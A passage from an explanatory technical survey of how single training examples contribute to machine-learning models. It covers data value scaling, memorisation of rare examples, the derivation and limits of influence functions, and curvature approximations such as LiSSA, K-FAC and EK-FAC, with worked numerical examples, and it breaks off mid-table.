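| 400 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 1,000 | 0.00032 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

At 100 examples, x is worth twice as much as y. At 10,000, y is worth five times as much as x.

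Covert and colleagues found many such crossings. In two tests with logistic regression, examples close to the boundary between the classes had lower exponents. Covert and colleagues suggest that almost any example helps a model find the rough position of the boundary, but only nearby examples can then refine it. Exponents also varied a lot among the examples closest to the boundary, so distance does not fully explain them. The exponent also depends on the type of model. Exponents from different types were moderately correlated for the photographs and reviews, and hardly at all for the physics data.

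The team tested whether this matters in practice by choosing 20 new examples from a pool of 1,000 and adding them to random datasets of 100 or 1,000 examples. They chose by predicted contribution at size 100, by predicted contribution at size 1,000, by Shapley value, or at random. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over 1,000 repeats.

| Chosen by | Photographs, added to 100 | Reviews, added to 100 | Photographs, added to 1,000 | Reviews, added to 1,000 |
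|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution at size 100 | 3.28 | 2.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Contribution at size 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 2.06 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Random choice | 2.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The examples that were best for the small dataset were little better than random ones for the large dataset, and vice versa. The Shapley value gave good choices only at size 1,000, so averaging over sizes did not produce a ranking that works at every size. The physics data did not show this pattern. At size 100, the best method gained 0.47 points and random choice gained 0.44. At size 1,000, all three methods gained about 0.2 points, compared with 0.03 for random choice.

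The team fitted the law to small models trained on 100 to 1,000 examples and tested its predictions up to about 10,000, so it is unknown whether the law holds for large neural networks. The law also assumes that the other examples are random, whereas a developer adds data to one particular dataset. If that dataset already contains b, a adds nothing, even if its average contribution is high. The 20 highest-ranked examples may also overlap, and Covert and colleagues warn that their method does not account for this.

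### Rare examples and memorisation

How much some examples contribute depends more on the number of similar examples in the dataset than on the dataset's total size. In Hutter's model of pure memorisation, a learner answers correctly only if it has seen the pattern before. The first example of a pattern with frequency p therefore raises accuracy by p, and later examples of it add nothing. The chance that k other random examples do not include the pattern is (1 − p)^k, so an example of it contributes p(1 − p)^k on average. The table gives this average in percentage points.

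| Other examples (k) | Pattern in 1 of 100 items | Pattern in 1 of 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0090 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.0037 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.0000005 |

The rare example keeps nearly all its value as the dataset grows from 100 to 1,000 examples, and becomes redundant only when the dataset contains several others like it. A power law appears only in the average over many patterns, not in either column.

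In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman proposed that neural networks memorise because many datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases that together make up a large share of the data. A model that has seen only one example of a rare kind can do well on that kind only by memorising the example's label. Such an example can look exactly like a mislabelled one, because nothing else in the dataset confirms its label. The most accurate model may therefore have to memorise some wrong labels along with the useful ones.

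Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory on images. They define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on the same dataset without that example. This is a leave-one-out effect measured on the example itself. If a network labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time with it in the training set and 15% without it, the photograph's memorisation is 0.8. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image.

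Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, because each image needs its own set of models. Feldman and Zhang instead trained models on random subsets containing 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so every model provided information about every image. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Each CIFAR-100 image was used to train about 2,800 of the models and left out of about 1,200.

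The result differs somewhat from the leave-one-out effect on the full dataset. In the duplicate example, b is missing from 30% of the subsets, so a would score about 0.18 instead of 0. Feldman and Zhang say that their estimate would be close to the Shapley value if each subset contained half the data. Under Deng and colleagues' definitions, that estimate would be closer to the Banzhaf value.

About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Many of the memorised images were mislabelled or ambiguous, so the useful ones probably contributed more to accuracy than the group average.

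The evidence for individual images is more direct. On CIFAR-100, the team found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the probability of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. Each memorised image therefore helped mainly with one or a few test images. For 774 of the 888 test images, only one training image raised the probability of a correct answer by 0.15 or more.

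Some of this value would disappear with a cleaner test set, because CIFAR-100 has known near-duplicates in its training and test sets. The pairs with an influence above 0.4, fewer than a fifth of the total, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Most of the other pairs looked very similar but were not from the same series. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each class, had only 35 pairs, as the theory would predict.

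As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. The number of images with memorisation above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. The fixed features already contained what the network had memorised, so leaving an image out of the last stage made little difference. Covert and colleagues also used fixed features for photographs and reviews. Their features came from networks trained on other data, so the comparison is not exact, but their experiments may have missed much of the value that rare examples have when a whole network learns from them.

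Later tests mostly support the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks, using influence functions to find memorised examples. On all three, removing these examples lowered performance markedly more than removing random ones. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead kept the data and used a penalty to suppress memorisation, on a version of ImageNet in which some classes had far fewer training images than others. The model then failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images, while performance on larger classes sometimes improved and sometimes did not. A penalty strong enough to stop memorisation might also disrupt other learning, but then performance on the larger classes should have fallen more consistently.

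Limits on memorisation therefore tend to harm rare groups the most. Differentially private training, for example, restricts how much any one example can change the model. According to *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), atypical examples are sensitive to such training because learning them relies on memorisation. The paper defines the tail by how unusual an example is rather than by how often its kind occurs, so an odd-looking 3 belongs to the tail even though the digit is common.

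A memorised example may also help with items that don't resemble it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare things it has memorised to handle combinations it has never seen. Counting only similar test images, as Feldman and Zhang did with their pairs, would miss this benefit. However, the theoretical work reviewed in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) suggests that more data can gradually reduce the need to memorise, and that whether memorisation is necessary depends on how it is defined.

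## How an influence function is derived

Measuring what single examples contribute takes many training runs. Feldman and Zhang, for example, needed 4,000 for one set of photographs. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how the model would differ if it were trained without a given example. It does this by using calculus to find how fast the model would change if the example counted for slightly more or less in training.

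### Origins in statistics

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad measurements can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what the abstract calls "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", the rate at which an estimate changes as a small amount of data with a given value is added to the dataset. For an average, this rate is the new value minus the average, so an extreme enough value can move the average any distance. For a median, the rate is limited because it depends only on whether the new value falls above or below the median. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace precursors of the idea to the 1940s.

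Other statisticians used similar mathematics to check fitted models. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far deleting one observation moves a regression's coefficients. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall pattern. Cook (1986) noted that Hampel's curve relies on the true distribution behind the data, and suspected that it might hinder more than help in judging single cases. The derivation below doesn't need the true distribution, because it only changes the weight of one example in the dataset.

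These early datasets were small, and the one in the 1980 paper had only 24 cases and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to machine learning, with thousands of parameters and tens of thousands of examples. Its central formula comes from Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

### The derivation

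Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example z, and let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the parameters that minimise R. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ.

1. Give z a little extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves to new parameters θ_ε.
2. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
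3. This holds for every small ε, so the left side stays at zero as ε changes. Its derivative with respect to ε is therefore zero too. At ε = 0 this gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0. The first term appears because the slopes of R change as the parameters move. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it describes how fast they change.
4. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
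5. A query q has a loss of its own, which changes as the parameters move. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate −∇L(q)·H⁻¹∇L(z).

Each training example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the two rates by −1/n gives the estimates for removal:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z)

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)·H⁻¹∇L(z)

The influence score is the second expression without the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example and so does not affect their ranking. A positive score means that removing the example would raise the query loss, so the example supports the model's behaviour on the query. *Under the Influence* (2026) and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) both use this sign. Koh and Liang's basic quantity has the opposite sign because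 it describes adding weight to an example rather than removing it. Han's team also calculate the query loss from the model's answer instead of the correct one, so a positive score means that the example supports the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

The score resembles the credit that Wang, Mittal and colleagues assign at each training step, which is also a product of two examples' gradients. The score also includes H⁻¹ between the gradients, to account for the effect of the rest of the data.

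### Removing one of five numbers

A one-parameter model that always predicts θ, trained with squared loss on the values 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, learns their mean, θ = 6. At that point, the gradient of the loss on 14 is 2(6 − 14) = −16, and the Hessian of the average loss is 2. Giving 14 extra weight ε therefore changes θ at a rate of 16/2 = 8. Removing 14 corresponds to ε = −1/5, so the formula predicts a change of −1.6. The true change is −2, because the other four values have a mean of 4.

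The gap arises because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. With extra weight ε on 14, the exact minimum is at 6 + 8ε/(1 + ε). The slope of this curve is 8 at ε = 0 and rises to 12.5 at ε = −1/5, but the influence function uses a slope of 8 throughout.

The same error shows up in the Hessian, which still includes the curvature contributed by 14. Removing 14 reduces the curvature by a fifth, from 2 to 1.6, and using 1.6 gives the exact answer of −2. This calculation is a single Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss, so it is exact whenever the loss is quadratic in the parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that it generally needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal, whereas an influence function can reuse one for all of them.

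As n grows, each example contributes less of the curvature, so the gap shrinks. The table shows the effect of removing an example 8 above the mean.

| Examples (n) | Predicted change | True change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.6 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 50 | −0.16 | −0.1633 | 0.0033 |
| 500 | −0.016 | −0.01603 | 0.00003 |

The predicted change is −8/n and the true change is −8/(n − 1), so the error is 8/(n(n − 1)). With ten times as many examples, the change is about ten times smaller and the error is about a hundred times smaller.

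Koh and Liang also extend the derivation to changing an example, by moving its weight from the old version to the new one. If 14 was a typing error for 4, the formula predicts that correcting it changes the mean by −2, which matches the actual change from 6 to 4. The prediction is exact in this case because the correction doesn't change the curvature.

### What the three factors do

The gradient ∇L(z) is the push that the training example z exerts on the finished model. At the minimum, these pushes cancel out. The example 6 exerts no push because the model predicts it perfectly, and removing it leaves the mean at 6. An example the model fits well therefore has a low score, while a badly fitted outlier can have a very high one.

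H⁻¹ converts the push into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples. The push moves the parameters a long way if few other examples depend on them, but hardly at all if many do, because even a small change would then raise the losses on those examples.

Suppose a model estimates the weights of two objects, A from eight readings and B from two. One reading of each object is 3 above the model's estimate, so the two readings have loss gradients of equal size. The Hessian is 1.6 in the direction of A's parameter and 0.4 in the direction of B's. The formula predicts that removing the reading of A lowers A's estimate by 0.375, and that removing the reading of B lowers B's estimate by 1.5, four times as much. The reading of A is largely redundant because the model still has seven other readings of A.

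Koh and Liang give a realistic example, a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from about 20,000 training examples, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four training children had an influence score 30 to 40 times as large, in absolute value, as that of the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients alone would not have exposed the problem, because 14 of its 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child.

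The last factor, ∇L(q), converts the parameter change into a change in the query loss. In the five-number example, the model's prediction of 6 is too low for a query of 10 and too high for a query of 3. The example 14 scores +64 for the first query and −48 for the second, which means that including it lowers the loss on the first and raises the loss on the second. Dividing by 5 gives predicted changes in loss of +12.8 and −9.6 when 14 is removed. The true changes are +20 and −8. The errors are larger than before because the formula also treats the query loss as a straight line.

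Simpler measures of similarity miss much of this. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and left out one factor of the influence formula at a time. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, though many of the 7s were actually harmful. Without the part of the gradient that reflects how badly the model fits an example, many images with almost no influence appeared important.

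### Leverage in linear regression

Linear regression shows when one example matters too much for the formula to be accurate. In this case, the exact effect of leaving out an example can be computed without retraining, using a quantity called leverage. The leverage h of an example is how much the model's prediction for it rises when its own label rises by 1. For a straight line fitted to n points, the leverage of point i is hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean x and the sum is over all points.

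The influence function predicts too small a change in the fitted line, and dividing by 1 − h corrects it exactly:

true change = predicted change/(1 − h)

In the five-number example, every value has a leverage of 1/5, and −1.6 divided by 4/5 is −2. If the same five numbers are the labels of points at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best line is 0.72 + 1.32x. Each point's residual is its label minus the line's prediction.

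| x | Label | Residual | Leverage | Predicted change in slope on removal | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.04 | 0.38 | −0.0024 | −0.0039 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.28 | +0.0256 | +0.0356 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.68 | 0.22 | −0.0136 | −0.0174 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.08 | 0.92 | −0.0096 | −0.1200 |

Removing the last point changes the slope the most, but the point ranks third by influence function. It lies so far from the others that the fitted line passes close to it, which leaves a small residual and therefore a small gradient. Removing it also removes most of the loss's curvature, which the influence function treats as fixed, so the true change in slope is 12.5 times the predicted one.

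For this reason, Cook combined residual and leverage in one measure. He applied it to data relating employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the greatest effect on the coefficients, although it had neither the highest leverage nor the largest residual, even after adjustment for leverage.

In ordinary linear regression, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters N, so the average over n examples is N/n. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, a typical prediction is about 1% too small. With only 2,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.5, and the true effect of a typical example is about twice the prediction. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a similar rule for logistic regression, a standard model for choosing between two classes, when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution and N is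 far below √n. The typical error in predicting the parameters after one example is removed scales as N^1.5/n², apart from logarithmic factors. The change in the parameters is proportional to √N/n, so the relative error is again about N/n.

The correction also works well outside linear regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, applied it to logistic regression, where the leverage also depends on how uncertain the model's prediction for the example is. In one test they added a mislabelled photograph of a car or truck to the training data, then predicted the effect of removing it. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the effect, while the corrected one came much closer. The correction takes little extra computation for models of this kind. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) uses a formula with the same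 denominator, and *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also uses the curvature of the remaining examples.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and curves upward from it in every direction. If a model predicts θ₁ + θ₂, the data can determine the sum but not the two parameters separately, so the loss is flat in one direction and the Hessian H has no inverse. If the loss has several separate minima, the formula describes how the current one shifts, but retraining might end at another.

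Koh and Liang deal with flat or downward curvature by damping, which adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction. This makes the inverse exist but changes the scores. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, damping of 0.01 divides the predicted movement by 11. Deng and colleagues note that the right amount of damping is hard to choose without the true effects to compare against.

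Training must also have reached the minimum, because step 2 sets the slope to zero. If training on the five numbers stopped at θ = 5, continuing would move θ towards 6 even with no example removed. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, a Newton step after reweighting an example has two parts. One finishes the training and is the same for every example, and the other is the change the influence function predicts. The scores can therefore still rank the examples correctly, although they don't give the total change.

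The approximation requires the change in weight to have a small effect. A weight of 1/n is small when n is large, but the point at x = 10 shows that one example can still dominate a parameter. Removing many examples at once can make the approximation even less accurate.

Finally, the loss has to be smooth enough to have second derivatives. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is zero for examples safely on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the rest. Straight lines have no curvature, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example is to the bend. When Koh and Liang applied the formula directly to this loss, it greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. They then kept the same trained model but calculated the scores with a slightly rounded hinge, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95. With a much rounder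 hinge, it was still 0.91. Rounding also works for penalties with a sharp corner, such as a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters.

### The first comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions held. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the strongest predicted influence, they retrained the model without that image. The actual changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the predictions.

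Their second test used a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the images. It had not finished training after 500,000 steps, and its loss did not curve upwards in every direction, so they used damping of 0.01. Over the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This was encouraging, but the test was lenient because each retraining run started from the trained network and lasted 30,000 steps, so it was likely to stay in the same valley. The correlation also shows only that the predictions were roughly proportional to the true changes, not that they were the right size.

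The team also used influence functions to find wrong labels. They took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, reversed a random 10% of the labels, and simulated a person checking the emails and correcting any wrong labels. The checks started with the emails that had the most influence on their own loss, which is an estimate of how much worse the model would do on an email if it had not trained on it. Over 40 repeats, checking in this order found the errors with fewer checks than starting with the emails the model fitted worst or checking at random.

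In linear regression, an example's influence on itself is proportional to its squared residual times its leverage. If the model fits two emails equally badly, this score ranks the more unusual one higher, which has more power to distort the model. The leave-one-out ranking that failed on emails in Ghorbani and Zou's test was based on each email's effect on test performance, which is much smaller than its effect on its own loss.

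## What influence functions measure in neural networks, and how they are computed

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a single minimum and that the loss curves upward from it in every direction. A large neural network meets neither condition. Researchers therefore change the curvature matrix before using the formula, which alters what the score measures. They also need shortcuts, because a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter is too big to store.

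### Why the classical formula fails

Large networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Suppose a network with a billion parameters outputs one number per image and is trained with squared loss until it fits a million images perfectly. The loss is then flat in at least 999 million directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save computing power or avoid overfitting, and the loss at that point can curve downward in some directions.

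A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows both problems. It predicts the product of its weights, and its one training example has the label 1. Any pair of weights with a product of 1 fits the example perfectly. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the squared loss has a curvature of 4 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

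If training stops early, at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the prediction is 0.25 and the curvature in the direction that raises both weights is −0.5. Because the influence function divides by this negative number, it gets the sign wrong. It predicts that giving the example more weight would lower w₁ and w₂ at a rate of 1.5 each, which would move the prediction further from the label.

The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters. Common losses never curve downward as a function of the outputs, so G has no negative directions. λI is the damping that Koh and Liang also used, with λ as its strength. The influence score becomes

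score = ∇L(q)·(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z)

In the two-weight network, G has a curvature of 1 in the direction that raises both weights and 0 in the other. Adding damping of 0.1 raises these to 1.1 and 0.1. The formula now correctly predicts that upweighting the example raises both weights, and it gives a rate of 0.68.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that G is close to H when the network fits every example almost perfectly, because the part of H that G leaves out is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. That part can be large early in training.

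### What the score measures instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out which change to the network this revised formula approximates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θ̂ be the parameters at which training stopped, and ŷᵢ the network's output for training example i at that point. Give example z extra weight ε, and find the parameters θ that minimise

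(1/n) Σᵢ div(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

where yᵢ is the output for example i with the new parameters. The PBRF describes how these parameters change with ε, and ε = −1/n corresponds to removing z.

- **Keeping the outputs:** div is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output, minus the loss at the old output, minus the change that the old slope would predict. For squared error it is simply (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)². The true label cancels out, so this term penalises the network for departing from its own earlier outputs, even if they were wrong.
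- **Reweighting the example:** εL(z, θ) pushes the network to do better on z if ε is positive and worse if it is negative.
- **Keeping the parameters:** the last term penalises the squared distance from θ̂. Its strength is λ, the damping in the influence formula.

At ε = 0, leaving the network unchanged is best because it makes both penalties zero. The PBRF is therefore well defined even if training stopped early.

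Suppose the model that predicts a single number θ is trained on the examples 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, and training stops at θ = 5 instead of the mean, 6. The table compares three calculations, all without damping, of how θ changes when an example is left out.

| Example removed | Continue training to the minimum | PBRF | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −1 | −2.25 | −1.8 |
| 6 | +1 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
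| 2 | +2 | +0.75 | +0.6 |

Every number in the "continue training" column includes the rise of 1 from finishing the training. If training had reached the minimum both times, the changes would have been −2, 0 and +1. The PBRF leaves out the extra training and comes much closer to these values. The influence function is a linear approximation to the PBRF, and here it is a fifth too small, as it was when training had reached the minimum. Damping shrinks it further; with λ = 0.5, the prediction for 14 would shrink from −1.8 to −1.44.

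An influence score for a neural network measures how much the loss on a query would rise if someone adjusted the trained network to fit one training example slightly less well, while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible. It does not measure how the network would have differed had it never seen the example. An example may have shaped the network early in training even if the example's gradient at the end shows no trace of this.

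### Five gaps between the score and retraining

Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five steps.

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining begins from random parameters, while the influence function describes a change from the trained network. When many sets of parameters fit the data, the two can end in different places.
- **Proximity gap:** damping adds a penalty for moving the parameters.
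- **Non-convergence gap:** the PBRF keeps the outputs where they are, while further training would improve them.
- **Linearisation error:** the influence function replaces the PBRF with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** computing that straight line exactly takes too long, so programs approximate it.

To measure each step, the team removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and trained the network under each successive version of the problem. The size of a step is the average distance between the resulting networks' outputs on the training set. Step sizes can be compared only within a row of the table, because networks in different rows have different kinds of output.

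| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, pictures of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
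| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The linearisation and solver errors were tiny for the image networks. In the transformer, the only language model in the test, they made up about 5% of the total. The other three parts of the total varied widely. AlexNet, an image network, had a warm-start gap of 13.4 on handwritten digits but a proximity gap of only 0.001.

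An influence function differs from the PBRF only by linearisation and solver errors, so the two should agree closely. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, their predicted changes in test loss had correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. The correlation between influence functions and retraining was no higher than about 0.5 for either way of retraining. The rank correlation with the PBRF was as low as 0.52 for one network, and 20 removals are too few to measure any of these correlations precisely.

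The gaps also depend on the developer's choices. Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five. Wider networks behaved more linearly. Raising the damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so a heavily damped score is easier to compute accurately but describes a more restricted change. Removing many examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

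Samyadeep Basu and colleagues had earlier called influence functions in deep learning "fragile" because they often disagreed with retraining. Bae and colleagues reply that the scores accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, which is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. This gives researchers a well-defined target for checking the computation, but it does not help anyone predict what would happen if a developer deleted a document and trained again.

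The PBRF also stays close to the finished network. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They leave open how well it captures the parts of training that people want to understand.

### Solving for the inverse step by step

The curvature matrix for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take about 62 petabytes, and inverting it would be harder still.

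Computing the score requires only the product of the inverse and a gradient. A program can multiply the inverse by the query's gradient once, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. Each query then requires one difficult calculation instead of one for each training example.

LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang popularised for this purpose, finds the product by repeated correction. To multiply the inverse by a gradient v, it starts with r₀ = v and repeats

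rⱼ = v + (I − η(G + λI))rⱼ₋₁

where η is small enough to keep the numbers from growing without limit. After enough steps, ηrⱼ is close to (G + λI)⁻¹v. Each step needs the product of G and a vector, which a program can compute from a batch of training examples without ever writing G down.

The number of steps depends on the curvature. The table shows two directions in which v equals 1, with η = 1 and the damping already included in the curvature.

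| Steps | Curvature 0.4 | Curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.49 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 633 |
| 5,000 | 2.50 | 993 |
| Exact answer | 2.50 | 1,000 |

In the nearly flat direction, stopping after 1,000 steps gives the same answer as adding about 0.0006 to the damping. Stopping early therefore changes both what the score measures and how accurate it is.

Bae and colleagues used 5,000 or 10,000 steps and averaged five repeats, even for small networks. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process has to be redone for every query.

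### Factoring the curvature layer by layer

Grosse and colleagues instead build a compact approximation to G once and reuse it for all queries. The method, called K-FAC, comes from research on speeding up training. They first drop all curvature terms that link parameters in different layers, which leaves one smaller matrix, or block, for each layer.

It then uses the structure of the gradients within a layer. Suppose a weight connects input i to output j. For one example, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and sⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The entry of G for two weights, one from i to j and one from k to l, is the average of aᵢsⱼaₖsₗ over the data. K-FAC assumes that inputs and slopes vary independently, so that the average of the product is the product of two averages:

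average of aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ ≈ (average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of sⱼsₗ)

The program now needs to store only one table for pairs of inputs and one for pairs of outputs, an arrangement called a Kronecker product. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so its full block has 36 entries, while the two tables have 9 and 4. The saving grows quickly with the size of the layer. The accompanying table shows how many numbers are stored for one of the largest layers in GPT-2 small, which links 768 units to 3,072.

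| Stored for the layer | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Weights | 2.4 million |
| Full block of G | 5.6 trillion |
| K-FAC | 10.0 million |
| EK-FAC | 12.4 million |

Inverting the full block would take on the order of 10^19 operations. Inverting the two K-FAC matrices separately takes about 3×10^10 and gives the inverse of their Kronecker product.

The slopes in these tables come from labels that the program draws at random from the model's own predictions. With the true labels, the average would not equal the Gauss–Newton matrix.

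K-FAC's assumption that inputs and slopes are independent can badly distort the curvature. For example, suppose a model has a single weight and two training examples, one with input 1 and slope 3, the other with input 3 and slope 1. The gradient is the input times the slope, so it is 3 for both examples, and the true curvature, the average squared gradient, is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared slope, also 5, and gets 25.

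EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this kind of error. It uses the two K-FAC tables only to find a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's weights, then uses the average squared gradient along each direction as the curvature. In the example, this gives 9 again. EK-FAC requires one additional number per weight. Damping is also easy to apply, because λ is added to the curvature in each direction.

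Language models need a further adjustment because the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues find the directions as if the tokens were independent, then use the passage's full gradient to measure the curvature along those directions. They set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. They also treat the attention layers and token embeddings as fixed, so the scores exclude any influence that passes through changes to those parameters.

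To check EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues compared its scores with the PBRF. They trained small networks on tables and images, optimised the PBRF objective directly, and measured how well the two sets of scores correlated across 500 random training examples, averaging over ten queries. They repeated the test on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries and approximating the PBRF with many training steps. In every test, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. It was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries.

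This validation gives the computation limited support. The team went on to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, 64 times as many as the largest model in the test. Agreement with the PBRF also doesn't show that the estimates match the effects of retraining, because the PBRF itself differs from retraining.

EK-FAC is still widely used. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which extends the method to groups of examples, says that using the damped Gauss–Newton matrix is standard practice and approximates the matrix with EK-FAC.

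### Which approximation does the most harm

Researchers designed K-FAC and EK-FAC to train networks, so a better approximation to the curvature does not necessarily give better influence scores. Hong and colleagues tested this by adding the approximations one at a time in networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian.

The influence scores were judged by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate it, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data, predict each retrained model's result for a query by summing the influence scores of the examples in its subset, and take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. A perfect ranking gives 1. Each setting took about 5,000 training runs on 1,617 small images of digits.

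More accurate curvature usually gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian did about as well as or better than the Gauss–Newton matrix. Next came separate blocks for each layer, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The next table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total curvature error and the total fall in LDS in an eight-layer network.

| Approximation | Error, 10 epochs | Fall in LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Fall in LDS, 1,000 epochs |
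|---|---|---|---|---|
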